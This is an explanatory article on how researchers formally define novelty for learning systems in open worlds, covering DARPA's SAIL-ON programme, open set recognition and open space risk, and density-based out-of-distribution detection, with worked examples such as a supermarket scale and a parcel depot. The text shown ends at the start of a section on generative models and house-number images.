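# Formal definitions of novelty for learning agents in open worlds, and whether one framework can unify them

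## What makes a situation new to a learning system?

In research on artificial intelligence, novelty means anything a learning system encounters that its training and design did not prepare it for. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2021) begins with three questions that this definition leaves open. Is a noticeable change novel if the system performs its task as well as before? Is a change novel if it harms performance but the system cannot directly perceive it? If a sensor makes a random error while the world stays the same, is the resulting input novel?

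Researchers have defined novelty in ways that disagree about which of three situations would be new to a robot vacuum cleaner. In the first, the owner repaints the walls, and the robot's camera records the new colour, but the robot cleans as usual. In the second, the owner waxes the floor, the wheels start to slip, and the robot, which has no sensor for friction, misses half the room. In the third, nothing in the house changes, but an electrical fault in the camera makes the robot briefly detect an obstacle in an empty corridor. Explaining the disagreement requires a few terms.

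### The parts of a learning problem

Training data are the examples a system learns from. For a supermarket scale that recognises produce, they might be several thousand labelled photographs of apples, pears and potatoes. The scale is a classifier, meaning it assigns each input to one of a list of categories. The distribution of the data is the set of probabilities with which different inputs occur. If half of what customers weigh in October is apples, apples have probability one half in October's distribution.

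An agent is a system that acts, such as the robot vacuum cleaner. The world state is the full condition of its environment at a given moment, including details such as the friction of the floor. An observation is the information about the world state that the agent gets through its sensors and their processing, such as a camera image. An action is what the agent does next, such as turning left. The transition function takes the current world state and the action and gives the next world state. For example, if the robot turns left when there is a wall on its left, it ends up facing the wall. A reward is a number that scores the outcome, such as one point for each square metre of clean floor.

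Boult and colleagues write these relations as two equations. The observation at time $t$ is $x_t = P(w_t)$, where $w_t$ is the world state and the perceptual operator $P$ turns world states into observations. The next world state is $w_{t+1} = T(w_t, a_t)$, where $a_t$ is the action and $T$ is the transition function. They warn that in many real problems the world changes in ways that nobody's assumptions cover, and the equation for $T$ then fails. A classifier also fits this scheme, because reporting a label can count as its action.

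Their example is CartPole, a standard simulation in which a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The world state includes gravity, the mass of the cart, the length of the pole and the force of a push. The program receives only four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. If someone changes gravity in the simulation, the program can therefore at best infer the change.

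A hypothesis set contains every explanation of the data that a learner can consider. If a parent uses only straight lines to predict a child's height from age, the hypothesis set consists of those lines. Because children stop growing, no straight line stays accurate for long, and a statistician would call the set misspecified.

In a closed world, such as noughts and crosses, everything the system can meet is fixed in advance, while in an open world, such as a city street, it is not. *A Novelty-Centric Agent Architecture for Changing Worlds* (Muhammad, Sarathy and colleagues, 2021) bases the distinction on whether designers know all the task-relevant concepts ahead of time and can build for them, as they do in a closed world. The paper notes that even there a sensor can fail or data can become corrupt, so surprises are still possible.

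### Unknown classes, distribution shifts and rule changes

An unknown class is a category of input that was absent from the system's training examples. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025) mention a new disease in medical images and a new species in wildlife photographs in *Introduction to open-world AI*. An ordinary classifier assigns such an image to one of the classes it was trained on, because those are its only possible outputs. The supermarket scale likewise labels the shop's first dragon fruit as an item already on its list.

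A distribution shift is a difference between the probabilities that generated the training data and those that generate later data. It can occur even when every item is of a familiar kind. In March, for example, the scale may weigh few apples and many potatoes, all of kinds it was trained on. If it learned to label doubtful items as apples, it will now make more mistakes.

A rule change alters how the environment moves from one state to the next, or what it permits or rewards. Ted Senator, a programme manager at DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, gave examples from chess in DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019). The board might grow in the middle of a game, rooks might start to move like bishops, or the goal might become capturing all the opponent's pawns. When rooks move like bishops, each position can still look ordinary, so a test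 that examines inputs one at a time can miss the change, which appears in the step from one position to the next. When the goal changes, the same moves remain legal and only the reward differs.

The three kinds overlap. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes a Monopoly simulator, first demonstrated in 2020, in which a user can raise the number of dice from two to as many as five. This changes a rule and also shifts the distribution of totals. Oriental Avenue and Connecticut Avenue, two properties of one colour, lie three squares apart. Two dice total three with probability 1/18 and three dice with probability 1/216, while four dice cannot total three. Owning the whole colour group therefore earns less with more dice, although every object on the table is of a known type. Kejriwal and Thomas call this kind of novelty "structural",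 as distinct from "distributional", and they judge that researchers have studied it far less.

### New relative to what?

Muhammad and colleagues point out that things in the world carry no label marking them as novel, and they define novelty relative to an agent's past experience and powers of inference. On their account, something is not novel if the agent has met it and remembers it, or has already derived it from what it knows. For example, a robot that knows about fences and about steel might work out the idea of a steel fence before meeting one. Something the agent could derive only with more time than it has is novel for practical purposes, and something it could never derive is novel without qualification.

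A forgetful agent therefore finds the same object new at every encounter, even if an observer has watched it meet the object many times. Boult and colleagues instead compare the present world state with a record of the states encountered so far, which they keep outside the agent so that it does not depend on the agent's memory. Under their account, the object is no longer new at the second encounter, even if the agent has forgotten the first.

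There are good reasons to define novelty relative to a single agent, and also to define it by one standard for all agents. An engineer wants to know what a particular robot will have trouble with, while an examiner has to decide in advance which items count as new for every robot that takes the test. Muhammad and colleagues observe that machine learning tests usually adopt the examiner's standard. They count an item as novel if it is absent from the training set, on the reasoning that any agent familiar with that set ought to notice the difference. Whether an agent can notice it depends partly on how finely the agent discriminates.

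Novelty can also be defined relative to the environment's earlier form. *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* starts with an agent whose expertise gives acceptable performance until a sudden, unannounced change to the environment degrades that performance. The agent must then find out when the change happened and what revised expertise will work. The comparison is between the environment before and after the change, regardless of what the agent has seen.

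How novel a change is also depends on the task. In Monopoly, a player must own every property of a colour before building on any of them. Kejriwal and Thomas imagine repainting Boardwalk, one of the two blue properties, in a lime green that appears nowhere else on the board. Boardwalk's owner can then build at once, and so can the owner of Park Place, the only blue property left. If both are repainted lime green, the game plays almost exactly as before. The double repainting is more novel if we count altered colours, but nearly all the novelty is in the single repainting if we consider the consequences for play.

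### From statistical detection to SAIL-ON

The oldest of the research traditions grew out of a shortage of data. Operators of critical systems have long records of normal running but too few records of failure to model what failure looks like. *A review of novelty detection* (Pimentel, Clifton and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual response, one-class classification, which models only the normal data and tests each new input against that model. A typical method estimates how probable an input would be under normal conditions and raises an alarm when the probability falls below a chosen level.

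The definitions from this tradition are broad. Markou and Singh (2003), in *Novelty detection*, define the task as identifying new or unknown data or signals that the system did not encounter during training. Pimentel and colleagues refer to test data that differ "in some respect" from the training data. Any new photograph differs in some respect from every earlier one, so what counts as novel depends mostly on the chosen alarm level.

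In 2013 Scheirer, Boult and two co-authors published "Toward open set recognition", which concerns classifiers that must sort inputs among several known classes and reject inputs that belong to none. The paper deals directly with unknown classes but does not cover games such as chess.

DARPA announced SAIL-ON, a programme on the wider problem, on 14 February 2019. The call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), followed a month later. According to the call, open set methods are reasonably accurate on well-defined tasks, such as detecting letters among images of digits, but do not apply when the environment, the task or the goals change during operation. The call also criticises researchers for often inventing the novelties on which they tested their own solutions, and the field for lacking a systematic measure of novelty.

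The call defines novelties as "situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". Because it compares situations with assumptions rather than past data, the definition can include a rook that moves like a bishop. A later passage of the call places these assumptions in the agent's model of the external world, whereas Holder and colleagues, including Senator, wrote in 2025 of the designer's assumptions. These may be missing from the agent's model. A programmer who stores the chessboard as an eight-by-eight grid has assumed a size for it, but the finished program may contain nothing that represents that size as a belief that could be false. The word "implicit" was presumably included to cover such cases, but it makes the assumptions very hard to list. Kejriwal and Thomas call the definition good and say it covers a very broad space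 of novelties. The programme's teams narrowed that space by agreeing on a set of categories.

Work under SAIL-ON ran from November 2019 to 2023. Its explicit goals included an "accurate and accepted theory of novelty", with measures that would correspond to the difficulty a novelty causes. Few participants thought they had much to build on. "There is no science of novelty," Kejriwal said in USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020). A slide in *OpenMIND*, by another team (Musliner, Pelican and colleagues), has the sentence "I know it when I see it, because I haven't seen it before" under the heading "Formal Definition of Novelty".

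### Why researchers wanted a common formalism

Part of the trouble was inconsistent naming. In *Analyzing rare event, anomaly, novelty and outlier detection terms*, Carreño, Inza and Lozano compare a study that predicts landslides with one that predicts train door failures. Both learn from past records of normal and abnormal cases and forecast over a fixed period, but the landslides are called rare events and the door failures are called anomalies.

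The term "novelty detection" is also used for different problems. One study trains a classifier to recognise epileptic seizures, using movement-sensor recordings that include seizures. Another trains a classifier only on X-ray images of clean food packages, then uses it to look for foreign objects. Only the foreign object is new to its classifier. Carreño and colleagues propose reserving "novelty" for cases like the food packages, where the training data contain only the normal class. Their scheme would make the classification literature more consistent, but it doesn't cover an agent whose actions stop having their usual effects.

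Researchers use the term "open world" no more consistently. Holder and colleagues report that some authors use it for learning under a changed distribution, others for learning with unseen classes, and others for the whole range of sudden change.

The vacuum cleaner example shows that better labels alone would not remove the disagreement. If the robot's model assumed white walls, the new paint violates that assumption and is a novelty under DARPA's definition, whether or not it affects the cleaning. Musliner and colleagues likewise allow for irrelevant novelties. Holder and colleagues, however, characterise open-world AI by changes that degrade performance, and the new paint does not make the robot clean any worse.

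The wax breaks an assumption about grip, so DARPA's definition covers it. Musliner and colleagues also cite a 2020 paper by Pat Langley, which defines novelties as detectable, sudden and persistent changes to the agent's environment. The wax meets this definition if a run of badly cleaned rooms is enough to make it "detectable". The phantom obstacle is an unknown signal in Markou and Singh's sense, but it doesn't meet Langley's definition because it is not a change to the environment and does not persist.

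Such differences matter in practice when one group builds an agent and another tests it with novelties kept secret from the builders, as in SAIL-ON. If the robot reports the phantom as novel, a tester who counts only changes in the house will record a false alarm, while the builder will record a success. Boult and colleagues, who came from several research groups and domains, say they had run into the difficulties of ill-specified novelty problems themselves. They wanted a formalism that would require researchers to state what they are comparing with what, or to omit it deliberately, and that would give different fields the same terms. They also hoped to predict where experiments with novelty would run into trouble, for instance where comparing world states and comparing observations give different results, as with the wax and the phantom.

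## When does an input belong to no known class?

The supermarket scale has to label a dragon fruit as an apple, a pear or a potato because it assigns probabilities only to those classes. It computes a score, called a logit, for each known class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If the dragon fruit scores 0.5 for apple, 0.1 for pear and −0.2 for potato, softmax gives 46%, 31% and 23%, and the scale prints a label for apples. Subtracting ten from every score would not change the percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between the known classes' scores.

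An obvious fix is to reject any input whose highest probability falls below a threshold. According to *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015), this helps somewhat but does not handle "fooling" images, which a network labels confidently even though a person sees no such object in them. Deep networks with such a threshold also still do not satisfy, according to the paper, the formal definition of open set recognition given in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013).

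An open set classifier must be able to reject inputs because nobody can collect examples of everything it might receive. For example, a biologist's program that looks for one species of fish has to handle anything else that might appear in the picture.

### Open space risk

A classifier reduces each image to a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The training examples take up small parts of this space. Scheirer and colleagues use the term "open space" for the rest, which is far from any known example. They argue that we have no good grounds for labeling points there, so it is risky for a classifier to assign any of open space to a known class.

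Their formula measures this risk for one class at a time, say potatoes. Let $f(x) = 1$ if the classifier accepts the point $x$ as a potato and $f(x) = 0$ if it does not. The open space risk is

$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) = \frac{\int_{\mathcal{O}} f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

Here $S_o$ is a large ball that contains all the training potatoes and the open space $\mathcal{O}$. Because $f$ is always 0 or 1, each integral is a volume. The denominator is the volume of everything the classifier accepts as a potato, and the numerator is the part of that volume in open space. The ball has to be finite because a ratio of two infinite volumes would have no meaning.

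The formula doesn't specify how far from the training examples open space begins. In *Towards Open World Recognition*, Bendale and Boult (2014) define open space as everything outside the balls of radius $r$ around the training examples, but someone still has to choose $r$. The review *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) calls defining $\mathcal{O}$ the main challenge in using the theory.

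A classifier could avoid open space risk by accepting only a tiny region around a single potato, but it would then reject nearly every real one. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open set recognition as finding the $f$ that minimises a sum:

$$R_{\mathcal{O}}(f) + \lambda_r R_{\mathcal{E}}(f)$$

The term $R_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the error on the training data, which include potatoes and examples of other known classes. The constant $\lambda_r$ sets the weight of that error relative to open space risk.

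### A coconut on the scale

Suppose the scale reduces each photograph to two numbers, one for how brown the item is and one for how elongated it is. The training apples fill a disc of radius 2 around (−5, 0), and the training potatoes fill a disc of the same size around (5, 0). A linear classifier separates them with a vertical line through zero, labeling everything on the left an apple and everything on the right a potato. A customer then weighs a coconut, which is much browner than any potato and lands at (25, 0).

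The linear classifier labels the coconut a potato, with more confidence than it assigns to real potatoes. If the score is the distance from the line, a typical potato scores 5 and the coconut scores 25. The logistic function, a standard way to turn such scores into probabilities, gives 99.3% for the potato and about a billionth of a percentage point less than 100% for the coconut. Rejecting inputs with low confidence therefore cannot catch the coconut. Bendale and Boult point out more generally that rejecting inputs close to a linear boundary does not control open space risk.

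A classifier with a bounded region labels a point a potato only if it lies within a fixed distance of (5, 0). The coconut is 20 units away, outside that region, so the classifier labels it unknown.

To calculate the risks, let $S_o$ be a disc of radius 30 around the origin, and let open space be everything outside the potatoes' disc. The right half of $S_o$ has area $450\pi$ and the potatoes' disc has area $4\pi$, so the linear classifier's risk is 446/450, or about 0.99. The table compares this classifier with four alternatives.

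| Region accepted as potato | Open space risk | Coconut | Training potatoes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right of the line | 0.99 | accepted | none |
| Vertical strip from 3 to 7 | 0.95 | rejected | none |
| Disc of radius 3 | 0.56 | rejected | none |
| Disc of radius 2 | 0 | rejected | none |
| Disc of radius 1 | 0 | rejected | three quarters |

The disc of radius 3 may well be the best choice for a shop, despite its risk of 0.56, because next week's potatoes could be slightly browner than those in the training set. Open space risk penalises any such generalisation.

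For linear classifiers, the problem gets worse with more dimensions. Scheirer and colleagues show that the risk is roughly $1 - (r_y/r_o)^d$, where $r_y$ is the radius of a ball around the training data, $r_o$ is the radius of the outer ball and $d$ is the number of dimensions. If the outer ball is ten times as wide as the inner one, the risk is 0.99 in two dimensions and 0.9999999999 in ten. One of the paper's experiments uses 3,780 dimensions to represent each image.

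Their remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, accepts a strip like the one in the table. It starts from a linear classifier and adds a second, parallel boundary on the far side of the class. They count the strip's open space risk as zero because a strip of fixed width takes up a vanishing share of the whole ball as the ball grows. But the formula above divides by the accepted region, not by the whole ball. By that measure the strip's risk approaches 1, because the strip extends without limit above and below the potatoes.

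The 1-vs-set machines did improve results in practice, scoring significantly higher than other linear classifiers in all but one comparison. Scheirer and colleagues treated each of 88 object classes in turn as the class of interest. They trained the classifiers on 70 images of that class and 14 from each of five other classes, then tested them on 30 images of that class and 435 images of the rest. They scored the results by F-measure, which combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct. Accuracy alone would be misleading, because a classifier that finds only one of 100 true cases but rejects all of 100,000 others is 99.9% accurate.

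Bendale and Boult later proved that if a classifier's score for a class falls as a point moves away from the known examples in any direction, some minimum score for acceptance bounds the accepted region and reduces the open space risk to zero. The same holds for weighted sums of such scores. But they warn that at that minimum score the classifier may generalise very little or not at all.

Deep networks do not generally belong to this family. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) argues that scores decrease in all directions only in a few shallow models, and it redefines open space using the network's internal representation of the input. Distance then depends on which features the network has learned, so a coconut is no longer in open space if those features do not separate coconuts from potatoes.

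### How open is a problem?

Scheirer and colleagues also proposed a measure of how far a recognition problem is from the closed case:

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

Target classes are the ones the system has to identify. If the numbers of training, testing and target classes are equal, openness is zero. In one experiment with the 88 classes, the paper gives an openness of 42% when the classifier trained on 30 negative classes. This matches the formula. With 30 training, 88 testing and 88 target classes, the fraction is 60/176, its square root is 0.58, and openness is 0.42. With three training classes, openness rises to 0.82. All three classifiers' F-measures fell as openness rose, although the 1-vs-set machine made far fewer false acceptances than the other two.

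Later papers do not always use the same formula. *Informed Mixing* (2025) gives openness as $\sqrt{2k/(k+u)}$, where $k$ is the number of known classes and $u$ the number of unknown classes, without the "1 −" in the 2013 formula. For six known and four unknown classes, this equals 1.10, and adding unknown classes to the test lowers it. The 2013 formula gives 13% for the same split if the six known classes are also the targets.

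Openness depends only on the number of classes. Fifty kinds of lorry would make the scale's problem as open as fifty new varieties of apple would, even though the apples would be much harder to reject.

### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

To test an open set classifier, an examiner needs inputs from unknown classes. Scheirer and colleagues point out that the examiner does know these classes but leaves them out of the training data.

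Researchers distinguish two kinds of unknown by what the system sees in training. A known unknown is a class whose examples are used in training only as things to reject, such as photographs of hands and shopping bags for the scale. An unknown unknown is a class that the system first meets in use. In *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, Günther, Cruz and colleagues divided a collection of photographs of 5,749 people into these categories. The 610 people with more than three photographs each were the known classes, the 1,070 with two or three were known unknowns, and the 4,069 with only one were unknown unknowns. The division depends on how many photographs the collection has of each person, not on how unusual their face is.

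Known unknowns give a classifier some information about open space. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) trains a network to keep these examples at least a set distance from the known classes in its internal representation. The paper presents this as an indirect way to bound open space, which is infinite and so nearly impossible to bound directly. One weakness of the method is that learning to reject hands and shopping bags may not help the network reject a dragon fruit.

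### Learning the new class

A shop would eventually need the system to recognise dragon fruit instead of rejecting it every time. Bendale and Boult therefore extended the problem to open world recognition, in which the system also has to learn the classes it has rejected. *SMART-Vision* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025), a survey of programs that recognise human actions in video, draws the same distinction between detecting novel actions, in the open set setting, and also learning to classify them, in the open world setting.

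Bendale and Boult define a solution as a collection of five parts, $[F, \varphi, \nu, L, I]$, which work in sequence.

1. **Recognise.** The system has one recognition function $f_i$ for each known class, and $\varphi(x)$ is the list of their scores for the input $x$. Each function must keep its open space risk under control.
2. **Detect the unknown.** A novelty detector $\nu$ examines the list of scores. In the simplest version it checks whether the highest score exceeds a minimum $\tau$. If so, the overall function $F$ returns the class with that score. If not, $F$ returns 0, a label reserved for unknown inputs.
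3. **Obtain labels.** A labelling process $L$ assigns classes to the inputs that the system has set aside as unknown. If it finds $m$ new classes, these join the set of known ones.
4. **Extend the classifier.** An incremental learning function $I$ adds $m$ new recognition functions to the list, each of which must again control its open space risk. The cycle then starts again with a larger set of known classes.

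Bendale and Boult would ideally automate every step, but their system relies on people for the labels. Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, describe a robot that greets hotel guests and collects labels by itself. When it meets a guest it does not recognise, it asks his name, takes some pictures and learns to recognise him under that name. Only some newcomers are worth learning, so in a real hotel the robot would need enough knowledge to work out whether a newcomer is a guest, a delivery driver or a dog before it could ask a sensible question.

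### Who decides what the classes are?

Everything so far assumes that the classes are given, but whether an input belongs to a known class depends on which classes are chosen. Three classifiers could be trained on the same photographs of animals, none of which shows a thylacine, an extinct Australian marsupial with stripes and the build of a dog. If the first has the labels "mammal", "bird" and "reptile", a thylacine belongs to a known class. If the second divides animals into marsupials, other mammals and everything else, the thylacine again belongs to a known class, though a classifier that relies on body shape may choose the wrong one. If the third has a label for each species in the training photographs, the thylacine belongs to no known class. When distance is measured between the images themselves, a photograph of the thylacine is equally far from the nearest training photograph in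 all three cases.

Scheirer and colleagues avoid the difficulty by assuming that an example either belongs to the class of interest or does not, with no nested classes. One could reasonably defend this by treating the choice of labels as part of the task. A system meant to separate mammals from birds does not need to detect that a thylacine is a new species. But "unknown class" then has no meaning until somebody has fixed a set of labels, and a robot vacuum cleaner on a waxed floor has no such set. In open world recognition, the answer can also depend on the labelling process, since a person who examines a purple potato that the classifier rejected may call it a new class or just another potato.

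The problem also affects standard tests in which the known classes come from ImageNet-1K, a collection of labelled images in 1,000 classes. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier finding by Bitterwolf and colleagues that over 40% of one widely used set of "unknown" images overlapped with those classes. For another collection, Places, the figure was 59.5%. If a classifier correctly recognised such an image, the test would count its answer as wrong because it had not rejected the image.

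Even with clean labels, finer classes tend to make unknown ones harder to detect. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) arranges classes in a tree and tests detection on unknown classes one to seven steps from the known ones. Unknown classes very similar to the training classes tend to produce confident mistakes, which Lang calls the "familiarity trap". *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) attributes failures of this kind to a real overlap between the classes. Its detector slightly changes the network's parameters and measures how uncertain the predictions become. This measure separates known from unknown inputs less well where they closely resemble each other.

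Open space risk does not capture errors on unknown classes that resemble known ones. A celeriac that looks like a potato is close to the training potatoes, so a classifier that accepts it as a potato can still have an open space risk of zero. An input can also be far from the training data yet belong to a known class. *SphOR* (2025) gives the example of a known type of lesion recorded with a different kind of medical scanner, and assigns this case to out-of-distribution detection, which compares inputs with the distribution of the training data.

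### Do detectors respond to what is new?

*SphOR* also reports a finding by Vaze and colleagues that well-trained ordinary classifiers often reject unknown classes better than specialised detectors do. The better a classifier is on its known classes, the better it tends to be at rejecting unknown ones. In 2022 Thomas Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed an explanation, the familiarity hypothesis. As Rabinowitz and colleagues restate it, deep networks detect unknown inputs by the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones.

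A network that has learned to detect fur, ears and wheels will find few of these in a picture of a jellyfish, so all its class scores will be low and the system will reject the picture. If the hypothesis is right, the system should make two kinds of error. It may reject a dog half hidden behind a fence as unknown, because fewer familiar features are visible. It may also accept a picture of a dog beside a jellyfish, because all the dog's usual features are present, and miss the jellyfish.

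Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that this happens because many features barely affect the score for a given class. The last layer of a network calculates this score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. Training leaves many of these weights close to zero, because features that matter for one class are often irrelevant to another. An unknown object may activate such features strongly without changing the score much. For one ImageNet class, the average score was 8.96 for true members and 8.14 for unknown images that the network had confidently assigned to it.

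Their detector, COSTARR, restores the lost information. It takes the features from both before and after weighting, measures how similar they are to the average for the chosen class, and multiplies this similarity by a rescaled class score. For the same ImageNet class, the averages became 0.65 for true members and 0.37 for unknown images, a much wider gap. In the main experiments, which used five networks and four sets of unknown images, COSTARR had the highest accuracy in every combination, but its margin over the best earlier method varied a lot. On NINCO, a set of images chosen to avoid overlap with ImageNet, COSTARR scored 0.693 against 0.675 with an older network, ResNet-50, and 0.756 against 0.755 with the newer ConvNeXtV2.

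To find out which features mattered, Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested versions of the detector with parts removed. They scored each version with a measure that combines correct labelling of known images with rejection of unknown ones. With ResNet-50 on NINCO, weighted features alone scored 0.365, unweighted features alone 0.681 and the full detector 0.699. With Hiera-H, another newer network, the three scores were 0.807, 0.809 and 0.812. So the suppressed features carry useful information, but they add little in the newer network. The large gap for ResNet-50 is hard to interpret because the reduced versions also used similarity to choose the class, so some of the loss may come from mislabelled known images.

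These results fit the familiarity hypothesis but are only an indirect test of it. COSTARR still scores an input by how far it departs from a familiar average, and it has no separate way to recognise something new. *Empirical Evidences for the Effects of Feature Diversity in Open Set Recognition* (2025) reports that networks with more diverse features can detect unknown classes better, though its experiments used only small synthetic datasets. A more direct test would be to add an unfamiliar object to a picture without covering anything familiar and check whether the detector's score changes.

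## When does an input come from a different distribution?

If an unfamiliar scanner records a familiar type of lesion, the image can count as novel under a definition based on the training distribution, because that definition depends on how probable the image is. It does not count as novel under a definition based on unknown classes.

A photograph or a weight can take so many values that the probability of any exact one is practically zero. Statisticians therefore use probability density, which is probability per unit. If 3% of potatoes weigh between 200 and 201 grams, the density at that weight is about 0.03 per gram. Under the density definition, an input $x$ is novel if

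$$p(x) \le \lambda$$

where $p$ is the density of the training distribution and $\lambda$ is a threshold. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, explain that users often choose $\lambda$ so that the accepted region contains a set share of the training distribution, such as 95%. A shop that weighs 2,000 items a day would then get about 100 false alarms a day even if nothing had changed. Infinitely many regions contain 95% of the probability, and the density definition selects the one where the density is highest.

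### New classes, new conditions and new frequencies

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which probabilities change. In a semantic shift, inputs come from unknown classes, such as the dragon fruit. In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same, as when the shop hangs a yellower lamp above the scale. The class frequencies can also change, as on the scale in March. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) includes this case under "label shift".

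Papers use different names for shifts that involve new classes. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses "semantic (label) shift" for a category that includes new classes, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept/semantic shift" for new classes.

A single input can show both semantic and covariate shift, which *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats as independent axes. For a driving system trained on cars in daylight, a bicycle is a semantic shift, a car at night is a covariate shift, and a bicycle at night is both.

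Detectors can easily confuse semantic shift with covariate shift. According to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), methods for detecting semantic shift have mostly relied on covariate shift. They work well when the unknown classes also differ greatly in style from the known ones, but their performance drops significantly when the unknown classes look similar and the test includes known classes in a new style. On the scale, such a detector might reject apples under the yellow lamp and accept a celeriac under the old lamp.

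### What a single input can reveal

Suppose potatoes make up 30% of what a shop's customers weigh in October and 60% in March. A March potato looks just like an October potato, so it has a high density under the October distribution and passes any reasonable threshold. It is twice as probable in March as in October, but that makes it only slight evidence of a change.

A sample can reveal the change. Among 50 items, the October frequencies would give 15 potatoes on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. A count of 30 is more than four standard deviations above that average, so chance is a very poor explanation. The sample is therefore novel, even though no individual potato in it is. Detecting this doesn't require labels, because a change in class frequencies also changes the distribution of the inputs, as *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out.

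### Density depends on the choice of coordinates

For example, a depot might handle cubic parcels with sides of up to one metre. The side length $x$ has probability density $2x$ between 0 and 1, so large parcels are more common than small ones. The depot sets a threshold to flag the 5% of parcels with the lowest probability density. The probability that a side is shorter than $x$ is $x^2$, so the depot flags parcels with sides under $\sqrt{0.05}$ metres, or about 22 centimetres.

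The depot then starts recording the area of one face, $Y = X^2$, instead of the side length. The probability that $Y$ is at most $y$ equals the probability that $X$ is at most $\sqrt{y}$, which is $y$. The density of $Y$ is therefore 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, so the low-density region has disappeared, although the parcels are the same and the area determines the side length. If the depot records volume instead, the density is lowest for the largest parcels.

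| Recorded quantity | Density | Parcels with the lowest 5% of densities |
|---|---|---|
| Side length, $x$ | $2x$ | sides under 22 cm |
| Face area, $y = x^2$ | $1$ | none stand out |
| Volume, $v = x^3$ | $\tfrac{2}{3}v^{-1/3}$ | sides over 97 cm |

The general rule for a change of coordinates $f$ in one dimension is

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}$$

Density falls where $f$ spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together. In several dimensions, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives replaces $f'(x)$.

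Le Lan and Dinh propose that, given unlimited data, an anomaly test should give the same answer under any continuous, invertible change of coordinates, since such a change loses no information about the input. Density thresholds violate this principle. For nearly any assignment of scores to inputs, Le Lan and Dinh construct coordinates in which each input's density equals its score. They also prove that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of two chosen points without changing the overall distribution. These results hold even if the system knows the true density.

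Le Lan and Dinh argue that these constructions are relevant even though nobody chooses features to mislead a detector, because cameras and image processing already transform inputs in ways that users do not fully understand. They also give an example with ordinary pixel values, in which a picture of 125 by 125 pixels is mostly black with a few white specks. The white pixels are rare, but their colours fall in such a narrow range that their density equals that of the black ones. A density threshold accepts both and flags only a particular dark grey that a viewer would hardly notice.

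One remedy is to divide the density by a second one, $q(x)$, that describes where anomalies are likely to be. A change of coordinates alters both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. In the depot, if $q$ makes all side lengths equally probable, the ratio is $2x$ whether the depot records length, area or volume. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test based on this ratio is also the best possible when both distributions are known. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) notes that the second distribution is hard to obtain, and lists substitutes that researchers have used, such as a model of background statistics or a uniform distribution. Choosing a substitute means guessing in advance what the novelties will look like.

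An engineer could reject Le Lan and Dinh's principle and argue that some coordinates are better than others, but that argument would rely on knowledge that the density definition doesn't include. For example, side length may matter more than volume at a depot whose conveyor belt drops small parcels. The reason to flag small parcels is then the engineer's knowledge of the belt.

### The typical set

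Density causes a further problem when inputs have many dimensions. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and we toss it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, but we would get it only about once in 38,000 attempts. Any one sequence with about 90 heads is less probable, but there are so many of them that we nearly always get one.

The typical set contains the sequences whose average improbability is close to what the distribution leads us to expect. For $N$ independent draws $x_1, \dots, x_N$, it consists of all sequences that satisfy

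$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log p(x_n) - H(p)\right| \le \epsilon$$

where the entropy $H(p)$ is the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the distribution and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. With logarithms to base 2, the coin's entropy is 0.47. A sequence with 90 heads has an average of 0.47 and belongs to the set. A sequence of 100 heads has an average of 0.15 and does not belong for small $\epsilon$, because it is too probable.

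A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, many more than there are tosses in the coin example. If these numbers followed a standard Gaussian distribution, the density would be highest at the centre, but nearly all draws would lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072}$, or 55, from it, where the density is lower by a factor of about $10^{667}$. A density threshold would therefore accept a picture at the very centre, although the distribution would practically never produce one, while a test based on the typical set would reject it.

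The typical set also depends on the choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh show that in coordinates where the distribution is uniform, $-\log p(x)$ equals the entropy everywhere, so every input belongs to the typical set.

### Why models preferred house numbers

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data and can produce new examples from it. Many such models also compute a density for any input, which seemed to make them ideal for detecting novelty. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then gave it photographs of house numbers from another collection, SVHN.

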